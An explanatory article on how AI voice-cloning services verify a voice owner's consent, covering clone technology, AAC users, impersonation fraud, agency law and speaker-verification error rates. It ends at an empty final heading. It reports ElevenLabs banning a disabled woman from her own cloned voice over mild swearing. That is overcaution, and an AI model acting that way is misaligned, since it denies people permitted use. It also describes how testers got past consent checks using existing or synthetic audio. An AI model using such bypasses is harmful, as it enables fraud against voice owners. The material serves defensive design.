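# How AI Systems Should Verify Consent Before Speaking in a Real Person's Voice

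## Voice copies, communication aids and the two ways to get consent wrong

A voice clone is a synthetic voice made from recordings of a particular person that can say any text. People who have lost their speech to disease or surgery use clones to talk to their families in something close to their old voices. Fraudsters use them to phone accounts departments and pose as the chief executive. The software does nearly the same thing in both cases, and the difference is whether the person whose voice was cloned agreed. Nobody can tell that from the audio, so an AI system asked to speak in a real person's voice has to find out some other way.

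The voice owner is the real person whose voice a system copies or in whose name it speaks. The requester is whoever asks the system to speak. They may be the same person, as when a patient types a sentence for her own voice clone to say, or they may be strangers.

### How a voice clone is made

Text-to-speech software turns written text into audio. A voice-cloning system also takes a sample of someone's speech and reads the text in that person's voice. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) details a common design, used in a small model from the San Francisco company Zyphra. First, a neural network reduces the sample to 192 numbers, called a "speaker embedding", which describe how the person sounds but not what they said. The main model then uses these numbers and the new text to produce a compressed code for the audio, with fifteen frames per second of sound.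 A decoder turns the code into a playable waveform. The model doesn't have to be retrained on each person, and the original sample is no longer needed once the 192 numbers exist.

In another method, which *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) traces to an earlier system, VALL-E, the model receives the sample, its transcript and the new text, then continues from the sample as if the speaker had kept talking. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS models offer both methods. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), continuing from a transcribed clip keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

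Cloning a voice takes very little audio. The Qwen Team advertise cloning from three seconds. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), average ratings of how closely the clone resembled the speaker were 3.87 with a two-second sample, 4.02 with six seconds and 4.03 with eight, so the last two seconds made almost no difference. In *Alania-2* (2026), which tested a Turkish system, similarity levelled off later. An automatic score rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with twenty to thirty, and beyond that the model began to garble its words. That test had only four speakers, and the two papers' scales are not comparable, but both results suggest that a voicemail greeting would be long enough. Noise is a bigger obstacle than brevity. When the background was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech, the Turkish model skipped between 29 and 49 per cent of the words.

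Clark and colleagues used a speaker-recognition model to score, on a scale to 100, how closely each clone matched the sample it was made from. They then scored other genuine recordings of the same people against the same samples. The clones averaged 81.2 and the genuine recordings 73.8, so by this measure the clones resembled the samples more than the speakers' own recordings did. The result needs some discounting because the developers had rewarded the cloning model for scoring well on this same measure during its final training. Also, when the recordings came from everyday settings rather than clean read speech, the genuine clips scored slightly higher than the clones (79.3 against 77.3). The scores don't directly measure how similar the voices sound to people, which the section on the law and on listeners covers. Still, the result is a problem for any consent check that relies on software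 to match one recording against another.

Access to the technology is also hard to restrict. ZONOS3-Mini runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone, and Zyphra has released the model and its training code. The Qwen models are openly licensed. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes how one extra layer and a fairly short round of training turned a general video generator into a voice cloner. If one assistant refuses a determined fraudster, they can therefore use another tool, though a hosted service with a good interface is still easier to use.

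### Communication aids and banked voices

Speech therapists were helping people talk through machines long before voices could be cloned in seconds. Their field, augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), covers the methods and devices that people use when they cannot rely on natural speech. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, a guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), lists several forms of AAC, including gestures, manual signs, picture boards and speech-generating devices. These devices speak aloud what the user types or selects. Some users touch a screen or keyboard, some press a switch, and others look at one letter after another while a camera follows their eyes.

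Some of these people were born with a disability, such as cerebral palsy or an intellectual disability, and may never have spoken. Others lose speech later, through a stroke, a brain injury, cancer surgery on the tongue or larynx, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease that the British usually call motor neurone disease (MND). ASHA cites an estimate that about 5 million Americans and 97 million people worldwide might benefit from AAC. Far fewer have a talking device. In the United Kingdom, by one estimate, 0.5 per cent of the population needs some form of AAC, but a survey of service providers found that only about one person in 6,500 was known to use a powered aid.

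Conversation through a communication aid is slow. Speech can run at over 150 words a minute, while *It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on the design of AAC interfaces, gives two words a minute as an example of how slow typed AAC can be. At those rates, a twenty-word sentence takes eight seconds to say and ten minutes to type. The delay disrupts conversation and can lead the other person to think less of the user. This makes it appealing to have an AI system guess the rest of a sentence, but it also leads to disputes, covered in a later section, over whose sentence it then is.

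For decades communication aids had only a few standard voices, so users didn't sound like themselves and many sounded alike. Voice banking is the older solution. A person records a set list of sentences while they can still speak, and a provider uses the recordings to build a synthetic voice for later use on a device. The number of sentences ranges from 50 to 3,000 depending on the provider, according to *Voice banking and message banking*, a leaflet for patients from the MND Association, a British charity. The leaflet now lists ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning company, beside the traditional banking services, so voice banking and voice cloning have in effect merged.

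In message banking, by contrast, the person records whole phrases and the device replays them exactly. It suits things where tone matters, such as a laugh, a call to the dog or "I love you", but it cannot produce a sentence that nobody recorded. Many people do both. KFF Health News' *Cancer Stole Her Voice* describes how the American cancer patient Sonya Sotinsky recorded phrases such as "Happy birthday" for the years ahead before surgeons removed her tongue and larynx. An AI company then used her recordings to build a clone, and she now types what she wants it to say. She had to find that company herself because, she told the broadcaster KQED, her doctors and insurer showed little interest in saving her voice.

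Some people don't record their voice before disease slurs it, so the banked version is slurred too. Some providers can repair it by blending in other voices, or a friend or relative who sounds similar can record a voice for the patient to use. People who have never spoken can receive a donated voice of a suitable age and accent. In all these donor arrangements, the voice owner is not the person speaking, so a rule that people may use only their own voices would exclude some of the people the technology helps most.

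The evidence on how much a personal voice matters to the people who use one is mostly testimony, though much of it is strong and comes from the people best placed to give it. *Voice banking*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT), names preserving identity as the main theme in patients' decisions, both among those who bank their voices and among those who decline because they believe no copy could replace the real thing. It also acknowledges finding no research that measured the value of a banked voice in everyday conversation. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) interviewed six AAC users, who had grown used to their device voices over time but rarely felt that the voices were fully their own.

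### Sound, words and authority

"Speaking in someone's voice" can mean producing the sound of that voice, choosing words that others will take to be that person's, or speaking with the person's authority, so that a listener may treat what is said as the person's own statement, request or promise. Because these often go together, it is easy to check one and assume the others are settled.

Suppose a woman has banked the phrase "Yes, I agree" on her communication aid. When she presses the key, the sound, the words and the authority are all hers. If a nurse presses it for her without asking, the sound and the words are still hers, and she fully consented to the recording, but she has not authorized the statement. Now suppose a man talks through a voice that his brother donated. The words and the authority are the man's, since the brother agreed to lend the sound of his voice but not to endorse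 what it says. If the device offers a finished sentence and the man accepts it with a glance, the authority is still his, provided that he read the sentence and meant it, even though the model supplied much of the wording.

An assistant that only writes text can do two of these things. It can choose words for a real person and present them as coming from that person, as in an email signed with a manager's name or a text message that opens with "Hi, it's Mum". No clone is involved, so a consent check that starts only when someone uploads a recording will never run. Speech or writing of this kind is proxy speech if the person has authorised it, and impersonation if they have not and the audience is misled about who is speaking.

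### False acceptance and false refusal

A consent check can fail by allowing a request that the voice owner did not authorise (a false acceptance) or by blocking one that they did (a false refusal).

Federal prosecutors in New York announced an indictment in November 2026 that gives an idea of what false acceptance can cost. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the sum at stake at $129 million ("super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI). The charges, which have yet to come to trial, are described in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). They allege that the defendants targeted thousands of companies, including hospital systems and a pet food company, over more than a year and a half. In the alleged scheme, an employee in accounts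 would get an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, with AI mimicking the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The employee would then speak to a supposed attorney, who gave instructions for the wire transfer. The voice clone was used only after a written message had falsely claimed the executive's authority, and a text assistant could have drafted that message.

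Voice copies can also cause losses that aren't financial. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in President Biden's voice. A political ally of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, had made it with ElevenLabs, and GZERO Media reported that the company banned the account in response. Private families are targets too, and *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes one such case.

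ElevenLabs has also banned a patient from using her own voice, the same sanction it had rightly applied to the maker of the robocall. Joyce Esser, who lives in Britain and has MND, had used the company's software to recreate her voice from old recordings. *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the original report by Jessica Hamzelou in *MIT Technology Review*. ElevenLabs sent Esser a warning after she typed a sentence telling someone to get their "arse in gear" and another about putting her knickers on. VICE's *Disabled Woman's AI Voice Clone Was Banned* reports that a representative told her the warning would be dismissed, but she lost access the next day. ElevenLabs later reversed the ban. The company had objected to her language, not her consent, but the ban was still a false refusal because she was asking to use her own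 voice.

Sarah Ezekiel's case shows how much a person can lose if a system refuses to copy a voice, and how easily a careful system might refuse. She lost her speech to motor neurone disease (MND) in 2000, and her two children grew up hearing her only through a robotic voice. About 25 years later, the assistive technology company Smartbox asked her for an hour of old audio. The BBC's *MND left her without a voice* reports that the family found only eight usable seconds, on a home videotape with a television blaring over them. Simon Poole of Smartbox used one tool to separate her voice from the noise. The result was thin and had an American lilt, so he used another program to predict the missing intonation. An old friend was impressed by how realistic the new voice sounded.

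In that request, the system receives a few seconds of a woman's speech, uploaded by a man. The clip comes from a recording she did not make for this purpose, other people are audible in it, and she cannot read a consent statement aloud. A fraudster's upload might look much the same. This request was legitimate because Ezekiel had taken part throughout and could approve the result through her eye-gaze device, but the audio file contained no evidence of either.

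With the same evidence, a stricter threshold reduces false acceptances only by increasing false refusals. To reduce both, a system needs better evidence of what the owner agreed to. Even a check with a low error rate can be wrong in most of its refusals. If a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are unauthorised, and its check is wrong 5 per cent of the time in either direction, it stops 19 of the 20 but also turns away 49 people who had permission. A designer might accept that ratio for calls to a finance department, where one false acceptance can cost millions. It is much harder to defend for a communication aid, where each of the 49 may have no other voice with which to complain about the refusal.

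## Telling proxy speech from impersonation, ghostwriting and performance

Collecting better evidence of consent takes effort from both the owner and the system, and many requests that involve a real person don't require it. Someone might ask an assistant to draft a toast for a bride to give, translate for a doctor, write a sketch about a prime minister, or text a grandmother in her grandson's name. These need different permissions, and the sketch may need none, so the assistant should first work out what kind of request it has received.

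### Three roles inside one speaker

The usual terms for these distinctions come from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who argued in his essay "Footing" (in *Forms of Talk*, 1981) that the word "speaker" combines three roles. The animator is the "sounding box", the body that produces the sound, sometimes through a loudspeaker or telephone. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal, a term Goffman used "in the legalistic sense", is the person whose position the words establish and who has to stand by them.

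In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three roles. Two people share them when a clerk reads out a witness's deposition, and three people share them when an interpreter translates a politician's speech that an aide wrote. The interpreter is the animator, the aide is the original text's author and the politician is the principal. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* discusses the anthropologist Paul Kockelman's proposal to extend the scheme from speech to all human action. That extension is useful here because an assistant may send an email or press "accept" for someone as well as talk for them.

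Goffman's three roles roughly match the sound, words and authority of the previous section, but voice clones complicate the role of animator because what produces the sound is now separate from the person whose voice listeners recognise. In the earlier case of the donated voice, the device is the animator, and the brother whose voice it uses has none of the three roles.

The author's role can also be hard to assign to one person. Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, describes a man called Chil whose stroke had left him with three words: "yes", "no" and "and". When his daughter-in-law Candy remarked that there had been a lot of snow last year, Chil objected with a string of noes. She turned to him and changed it to "the year before last", and he said yes. Candy chose and spoke the words, but the claim was plainly Chil's, since she had just asserted something else and was offering the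 new version for him to accept or reject. Goodwin concludes that Chil was the statement's principal and a crucial author of it, and that Goffman's scheme goes wrong by treating the speaker in isolation from the other people in the conversation.

This is one exchange in a family that knew Chil well, so it doesn't show how often such guesses are right. It does show that an assistant can't identify a sentence's author by finding out who worded it. Chil could claim the sentence as his because he had the power to refuse it, which he had used a second earlier.

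### The familiar arrangements

In aided speech, such as when a woman types a sentence into her speech-generating device, the speaker is both the author and the principal, and the device only produces the sound. An interpreter produces the sound and also chooses the words in the new language, but the original speaker is still the one committed to what is said. A ghostwriter composes a text, and the client takes responsibility for it by delivering or signing it. A lawyer negotiating a settlement speaks in her own voice and largely in her own words, but openly on behalf of a client, who has to keep the agreement.

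An actor's lines don't commit anyone to what they say. Goffman treats acting and mockery as relatives of quotation, in which the performer introduces a figure and listeners attribute the words to that figure. His example is someone who is tired of hearing "shut the window" and repeats it in a strident voice, which nobody in the room takes as a new request. Impersonation also involves a performer and a figure, but the listeners don't know there is a performer.

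### How interpreters say "I"

Interpreters routinely say "I" to mean the person they are interpreting. California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025) requires them to keep first-person statements in the first person and not introduce them with "He says". The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Contract Court Interpreters in The Federal Court* has the same rule, under the instruction "Preserve the voice of the speaker". If a witness says in Spanish that she was at home, the interpreter says "I was at home", and everyone in court understands that "I" means the witness.

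The arrangement works because interpreters mark the moments when they speak for themselves. An interpreter who has misheard says, "May the interpreter request a clarification?" The California Courts also require interpreters in remote hearings to include the word "Interpreter" in their screen names. Garcia Beyaert (2015), in standards for community interpreters, explains that interpreters use direct speech because it helps both parties stay responsible for their own dialogue, which the standards call communicative autonomy.

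An interpreter who speaks as "I" for someone else may not improve on what that person said. "Interpreters are not editors", according to Washington Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021). They must not turn "No" into "No, Your Honor", and they must keep hesitations and swear words, the latter at the same strength. They don't imitate a stutter, however, because the court can already hear it. An interpreter who objected to Joyce Esser's "arse", as ElevenLabs did, would be breaking the profession's rules.

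American courts disagree about whether interpreters are neutral channels, a question that arises when prosecutors want to use something a defendant said through an interpreter outside court. The Ninth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court for the western states, restated in an unpublished ruling that a translator and a defendant count as the same speaker if the translator is "a mere language conduit". Judges decide this using four factors: who supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to distort, how skilled the interpreter was, and whether later conduct was consistent with the translated words. Most courts take a similar approach, but Ross (2014), in *A Defendant's Right to Confront His Translated Statements*, reports that the Eleventh Circuit does not. Bolitho, in *The Hearsay and Confrontation Clause Problems*, objects that the conduit theory relies on a false account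 of interpreting.

Bolitho seems right about that. The Washington manual points out that an interpreter can't put the English word "nurse" into Russian without knowing whether the nurse is a man or a woman, so even a faithful rendering involves choices. But the four factors don't depend on the conduit picture. They are reasonable grounds for treating a reworded statement as the speaker's own, and they apply fairly well to software that rewords what people type. The factors would then be who chose the system, whether its operator gains from any distortion, how accurate it is, and whether the voice owner afterwards acted as though the system's words were her own.

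The comparison with court interpreters fails in one respect. People in a courtroom can see that one person is speaking for another, but listeners can't see or hear that a cloned voice is a system speaking for someone. A system that talks in someone's cloned voice should therefore use a different voice for its own remarks, such as a low-battery warning or a request to repeat something.

Telephone relay services are closer to the case of a clone, because the listener can't see anyone. The FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes how they work in the United States. A deaf caller signs over video to an assistant, who speaks the message to the hearing party, or the caller types and the service turns the text into speech. Providers check users' identities at registration. For the typed service, a provider might post a card to the user's address or look at an identity document on camera.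 Users of the video service also give a date of birth and part of a social security number, and they can make calls for up to two weeks while the check is pending. The regulator was mainly worried about false billing, not impersonation, so these rules don't show how well such checks stop impostors. Still, the sequence suits a communication aid, because the provider verifies the person once, lets them talk in the meantime, and doesn't recheck their identity for every sentence.

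### Actual and apparent authority

An agent can make new commitments for someone, whereas an interpreter passes on commitments that person has just made. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control. An agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wants him to act that way. He has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes he has the principal's authority and that belief is traceable to something she said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) points out that both depend on a reasonable belief, the agent's for actual authority and the outsider's for apparent authority.

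Suppose a shop owner tells her buyer to stop ordering stock but never tells the suppliers. The buyer has lost his actual authority, but suppliers who have filled his orders for years can still reasonably rely on him, so the owner may have to pay for what he orders.

Apparent authority "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent", according to the model jury instruction in the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* (2025). By analogy, if a man clones his employer's voice and speaks through it, the clone is no evidence that she authorised him, however good it is, because he made it himself. If she had told her bank to expect instructions in her cloned voice, that would be evidence, because it came from her. Her silence can count as well. Under the American Law Institute's rule on estoppel, a person can be liable if she knows that others falsely believe someone is acting for her and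 may suffer a loss as a result, but takes no reasonable steps to correct them.

These rules govern who bears a loss or has to honour a contract, not who may imitate whom, and nobody wrote them for voice clones. They still show that permission must be sought in the owner's words and conduct. An assistant can't supply it. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, holds that a computer program cannot be an agent at all, even when it serves as an intermediary. So if a requester asks an assistant to speak for someone else, permission depends on what the person being spoken for told the requester.

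An agent must also stay within the scope of their authority, and the law doesn't let anyone delegate certain acts. The authority ordinarily ends once the agent learns that the principal has died or permanently lost capacity, although a written instrument can preserve it through a loss of capacity. That exception is important for people with degenerative diseases.

### A test with two questions

An assistant can classify most requests by asking two questions. Did the person who will seem to endorse the words authorise this act? Will listeners form a false belief about who is speaking or who endorses the words?

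If the person authorised the speech and listeners won't form a false belief, the request is for proxy speech, whether through a device, an interpreter, a ghostwriter or an agent. If the person didn't authorise it and listeners will be misled, it is impersonation. Parody and open quotation are unauthorised but don't mislead listeners. In a fourth case, the person has authorised the speech but it misleads listeners anyway. This case has no everyday name, and a system that checks only for consent will allow it.

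The words "this act" are there for cases like the nurse who pressed "Yes, I agree" without asking the patient. In the second question, not every false belief counts. An audience may think a mayor wrote a speech that an assistant wrote for her, but if she read it and adopted it, they are still right about whom to hold to it, so their mistake doesn't count. Sometimes what matters most is who composed the words, as with a student's essay or a witness's account of a crime. The wrong in those cases is cheating or false evidence, which resembles the law's category of acts that nobody can delegate, and an assistant needs a separate rule for it.

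### Three hard cases

A sales manager agrees to let an automated assistant phone suppliers in her cloned voice and settle delivery dates, which her company will honour. One supplier, thinking she is on the line, mentions that his warehouse has flooded and hangs up believing that she knows. Her consent doesn't correct his false belief about who is speaking, and he may well act on it. The assistant would correct it by saying at the start of the call that it is an automated assistant ringing on her behalf. When a patient types each sentence for her own cloned voice to speak, the person who answers the phone has no such false belief, because she is the one talking to them.

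Suppose a comedian wants a minute of the prime minister's cloned voice announcing a compulsory register of garden gnomes. The prime minister hasn't agreed, and nobody at the show will believe the announcement. This is parody, and an assistant that refused it as impersonation would be misclassifying it. However, someone could cut out ten plausible seconds and post them for listeners who would have only the voice to go on. The robocall in President Biden's voice reached New Hampshire voters with nothing to suggest a performance. An assistant should therefore consider who is likely to hear the recording as well as what the requester intends, and it can build the joke or a spoken label into the audio so that neither is easy to remove.

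A "parody" label establishes only that the audience isn't deceived. A clone that humiliates a former girlfriend in front of people who know it is fake may still wrong her badly. Copying the voice may also require separate permission, and developers and legislators allow for parody in different ways.

In the last case, which involves no audio, a son asks for a letter to an insurer, written as "I" and ready for his mother to sign. She has authorised nothing so far, but requiring her authority before writing would block ordinary help, and it isn't necessary because a draft commits nobody. She gives her authority later, when she reads the letter, understands it and signs. The assistant can leave the signature blank and suggest that she check the facts. If the son means to sign her name himself, he needs her permission first, and it would be more honest for him to write openly as her son. Her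 permission is also needed first if the assistant can send the letter straight from her email account, because she would otherwise have no chance to refuse.

### Eight requests classified

In the table, "sound" means the person whose voice a listener would recognise, and "authority" means whoever has agreed to take responsibility for the words. Assigning a case to a class requires facts that the assistant often won't have.

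| Request | Sound | Words | Authority | Listener's likely belief | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A patient types a sentence for her own clone to say | The patient | The patient | The patient | She is talking to me (true) | Aided speech |
| A doctor has her words translated aloud in her cloned voice, and the patient knows | The doctor | The doctor's meaning in the system's wording | The doctor | The doctor is speaking through a translator (true) | Interpreting |
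| A mayor asks for a speech to deliver herself | The mayor | The assistant, then the mayor's edits | The mayor, once she adopts it | The mayor stands behind it (true) | Ghostwriting |
| A son asks for a letter that his mother will read and sign | None | The son and the assistant | The mother, once she signs | The mother stands behind it (true) | Ghostwriting |
| A customer has an assistant book a table for her in a stock voice, and it announces itself | Nobody the listener knows | The assistant | The customer, within her instructions | An assistant is calling for a customer (true) | Acting for a principal |
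| A manager's clone negotiates with suppliers and gives no notice | The manager | The assistant | The manager | The manager is on the line (false) | Authorised but misleading; disclose or don't call |
| A comedian wants an absurd speech in the prime minister's voice for a show | The prime minister | The comedian and the assistant | Nobody | This is a joke (true) | Parody |
| A stranger wants a text that begins "Hi, it's Mum" and asks for money | None | The stranger and the assistant | Nobody | My mother sent this (false) | Impersonation |

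## Checking that the voice's owner agreed to a copy

When a request requires copying someone's voice, the simplest way to find out whether the owner agreed is to ask the requester. Many cloning services have done only that, by having the user tick a box beside a sentence such as "I have the right to clone this voice". Fraudsters tick it as readily as anyone else, so the box does little except help the company hold a user responsible afterwards.

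Evidence of consent is better when it comes from the voice's owner. In a consent recording, the owner reads aloud a statement agreeing to the clone. The service transcribes the recording to check the words, compares the voice with the sample it will clone, and keeps the recording in case anyone later disputes the permission. The owner should also be able to withdraw permission. Services differ in how they handle each of these steps, and some skip several.

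### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of what these services do in practice. Brookman (2025) explained the method in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Researchers took publicly available audio of a Consumer Reports employee and tried to clone the voice with six free or cheap products. They easily succeeded with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked only for a ticked box or a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI required the user to speak a specific phrase first.

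The researchers also found that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new customers for only a name, an email address or both. Descript therefore had one of the weakest identity checks, although its consent check was among the better ones.

Resemble AI required users to record live, but according to NBC Miami the testers easily got past this with existing audio, and only Descript's spoken statement was somewhat effective. The Resemble AI bypass probably explains why Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* counts five products with easily bypassed safeguards while Consumer Reports counts four that failed to take basic steps. The test didn't measure error rates, but this hardly matters for the four products that required only a declaration, since nothing in their process could have stopped an impostor.

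PlayHT, one of the six products, closed at the end of 2025. Meta had bought its maker that July, as Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices*.

Speechify has since stopped accepting the owner's name and email address as proof of consent from software developers, who must now send a recording of the owner reading a phrase that Speechify has just issued. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that the company switched off the old route on 23 September 2026, with less than its usual twelve months' notice, because it considered unverified cloning a safety liability. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, alleges that in their tests Speechify's products for ordinary users still relied on a tick box and on a script that the software didn't check anyone had read.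 The complaint dates from July, before the switch-off, and covers different products, so it is not evidence against the new developer check.

ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it already screened customers, used a spoken "voice captcha" and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. It offers quick "instant" clones and more faithful "professional" ones. One of its pages describes a voice verification step for both, but another describes recorded verification only for professional clones, while users of instant clones confirm that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice. It is unclear whether Descript, Lovo or Resemble AI have changed their checks.

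The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress has published letters that Senator Margaret Hassan sent in April 2026 to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED. She asked whether ElevenLabs requires live recording or a unique script, and how many unauthorised clones it caught before and after they were made. Outsiders would need those numbers to judge any of these checks. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs pointed to its blocks on celebrity voices and its automated and human reviews. The other three companies did not immediately respond.

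### The phrase and the transcript

The value of a consent recording depends first on how the service chooses the words, since anyone can say "I agree". OpenAI uses one fixed sentence, which it publishes in 16 languages. The English version begins "I am the owner of this voice". The customer uploads a recording of the sentence and a separate voice sample of up to a minute, and the check fails if the recording departs from the script. Fixed wording is easy to translate and test, but because it never changes, someone could reuse a recording without the owner's knowledge. OpenAI limits misuse by offering cloning from recordings only to eligible customers, allowing each organisation 20 such voices, and rejecting consent recordings that belong to a different project.

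A newly issued phrase helps prevent old recordings from being passed off as consent, because nobody could have known to record it beforehand. Speechify's phrase works once, expires soon after issue and is tied to one customer's workspace. According to Speechify's *Voice Cloning API*, a refused attempt uses up the phrase, so each retry needs a new one.

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), a demonstration from a company that hosts open AI models, uses a language model to write two sentences for the speaker to read aloud in each session. The first gives consent and names the cloning model. The second is about a random everyday topic, such as the weather, which makes the pair hard to predict and gives the clone a wider range of vowels and consonants to learn from. Hugging Face recommends recording the audio directly from a microphone and not accepting uploads.

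Speech-recognition software then transcribes the recording and compares the text with the phrase. Refusals at this stage often result from honest mistakes, so the error message should identify the problem. Speechify returns separate codes for a misread phrase, a speaker who doesn't match the sample, and a recording with too little usable speech. An owner who stumbled over a word then knows to read the phrase again, while a requester who recorded it in their own voice learns that rereading won't help.

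Transcription establishes what someone said but not who said it. Until August 2026, Speechify's new process therefore let an account holder read the consent phrase on the owner's behalf. The company then began comparing the voice on the consent recording with the voice in the sample, according to its *API* changelog. Hugging Face's demonstration avoids the need for this comparison by building the clone from the consent recording itself, so the model can only copy the voice that agreed.

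### How software compares two voices

Speaker verification is an automatic test of whether two recordings come from the same person. The software turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers like those the cloning models described earlier use to represent a voice, and compares the two embeddings. Developers train the software to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person and dissimilar ones for recordings of different people. xAI's *Custom Voices* describes this method, and Ahmed (2024), in *Our Commitment to Consent*, says that Resemble AI built an open-source model, Resemblyzer, for the same purpose.

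The usual way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds the results. The bottom adjusts for the lists' overall magnitudes, so that only their patterns affect the score. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The service picks a threshold and accepts any pair that scores at or above it.

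No threshold separates owners from impostors perfectly. A cold, a cheap microphone or a noisy kitchen lowers the score between two recordings of the same person, and some strangers sound alike. In an invented example, pairs from the same person average 0.72, pairs from different people average 0.30, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.53 would let through about 1 per cent of impostors and block about 3 per cent of owners. Raising it to 0.60 would let through only 0.1 per cent of impostors but block 11.5 per cent of owners.

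Engineers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common. Here it is 1.8 per cent, at a threshold of 0.51. Designers can use this rate to compare two systems but not to choose a threshold, since that choice depends on how much worse one error is than the other. OpenAI and xAI describe their checks without giving a threshold or an error rate.

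Some genuine owners fail these tests. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises people to cut background noise, use a microphone that sounds like the one they originally recorded with, and speak in a similar style. Anyone who runs out of attempts must wait 24 hours or ask the support team to investigate. ElevenLabs also gives people ten seconds to read the prompt aloud. Most customers can do this easily, but someone whose speech is failing may not be able to. The next section covers manual checks for such people.

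### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a service receives 10,000 cloning requests, of which 2 per cent are unauthorised, and uses the threshold that gives 1 per cent false acceptance and 3 per cent false refusal. It would accept 2 of the 200 unauthorised requests and refuse 294 of the 9,800 authorised ones.

Raising the threshold from 0.53 to 0.60 would probably stop those last two impostors from making unauthorised clones, but it would also block more than 800 additional owners, bringing the total to about 1,130.

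Letting people try again can reduce refusals. If attempts were independent, a second try would cut the number of blocked owners from 294 to about 9, while the number of successful impostors would rise only from 2 to 4. But real attempts aren't independent. Someone who failed because a lorry went past will probably pass next time, while someone whose speech has slurred since they made the sample will probably keep failing. The few owners still blocked after several attempts are therefore likely to include many of the people a refusal would harm most, so the service should send them to a human reviewer and not just invite another attempt.

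### Why synthetic consent audio changes the numbers

The 1 per cent figure comes from comparing recordings of different people speaking in their own voices. It no longer applies if the consent audio is synthetic, because the software is then comparing the owner's voice with an imitation of it.

In Clark and colleagues' tests, described earlier, clones matched the samples about as well as genuine recordings did. If impostors' clones match as well in a service's software, a threshold that admits 97 per cent of owners will also admit 97 per cent of clones. In the example, 194 of the 200 impostors would pass instead of 2. If only one impostor in ten used a clone, about 21 would pass.

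A stricter threshold would refuse genuine owners at least as fast as clones, so it doesn't solve this problem. Asking the speaker to read a new phrase doesn't solve it either, since a clone can say any text. Hugging Face acknowledges that its consent gate is "not foolproof" for this reason, and suggests also checking where the audio came from.

One such check is live capture, in which a service records the user through its own page, reading a phrase that expires within minutes. This rules out most old files and gives an impostor less time to prepare. xAI transcribes its phrase as the user speaks. However, a microphone picks up any sound that reaches it, and the failure of Resemble AI's live recording in the Consumer Reports test shows that a recording made live may not be of a person speaking live. Software can also convert one person's speech into another's voice during a conversation. Hassan's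 letters cite research by the security firm NCC Group, which found that people with limited money and technical skill can obtain the tools. A service can add a detector for synthetic speech, but the detector will make errors, and a new cloning model may defeat one trained on older models. ElevenLabs says its own check can establish that the requester was present and taking part but can't guarantee that the recording belongs to them.

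The value of an identity check depends on whose identity the company checks. Consumer Reports recommends collecting customers' credit card details so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to whoever made it. This may also deter people who don't want to be found. But it doesn't show that the voice's owner agreed, because a customer who has provided those details can still clone an ex-wife's voice without her consent.

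Checking the owner's identity is harder than matching two recordings but more useful, because a match shows that the same person made both recordings but doesn't identify that person. A reviewer on a video call can compare a face with an identity document and ask the person whether they understand what they are agreeing to. The Consumer Federation of America suggests having the owner confirm from their own account. The confirmation then comes directly from the owner instead of through the requester. Evidence that traces back to the person being represented also matters in the law of agency, described in the previous section. This method works only if the service has some independent reason to think that the account belongs to the owner, so an address that the requester has just typed in isn't enough.

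These measures take time, exclude some people who lack documents, and give the company more sensitive data to store. Requiring a video interview would be excessive for someone who wants to narrate their own holiday film, but a recorded sentence is not enough proof of consent for a clone meant for calling a company's finance department.

### Keeping the record and withdrawing consent

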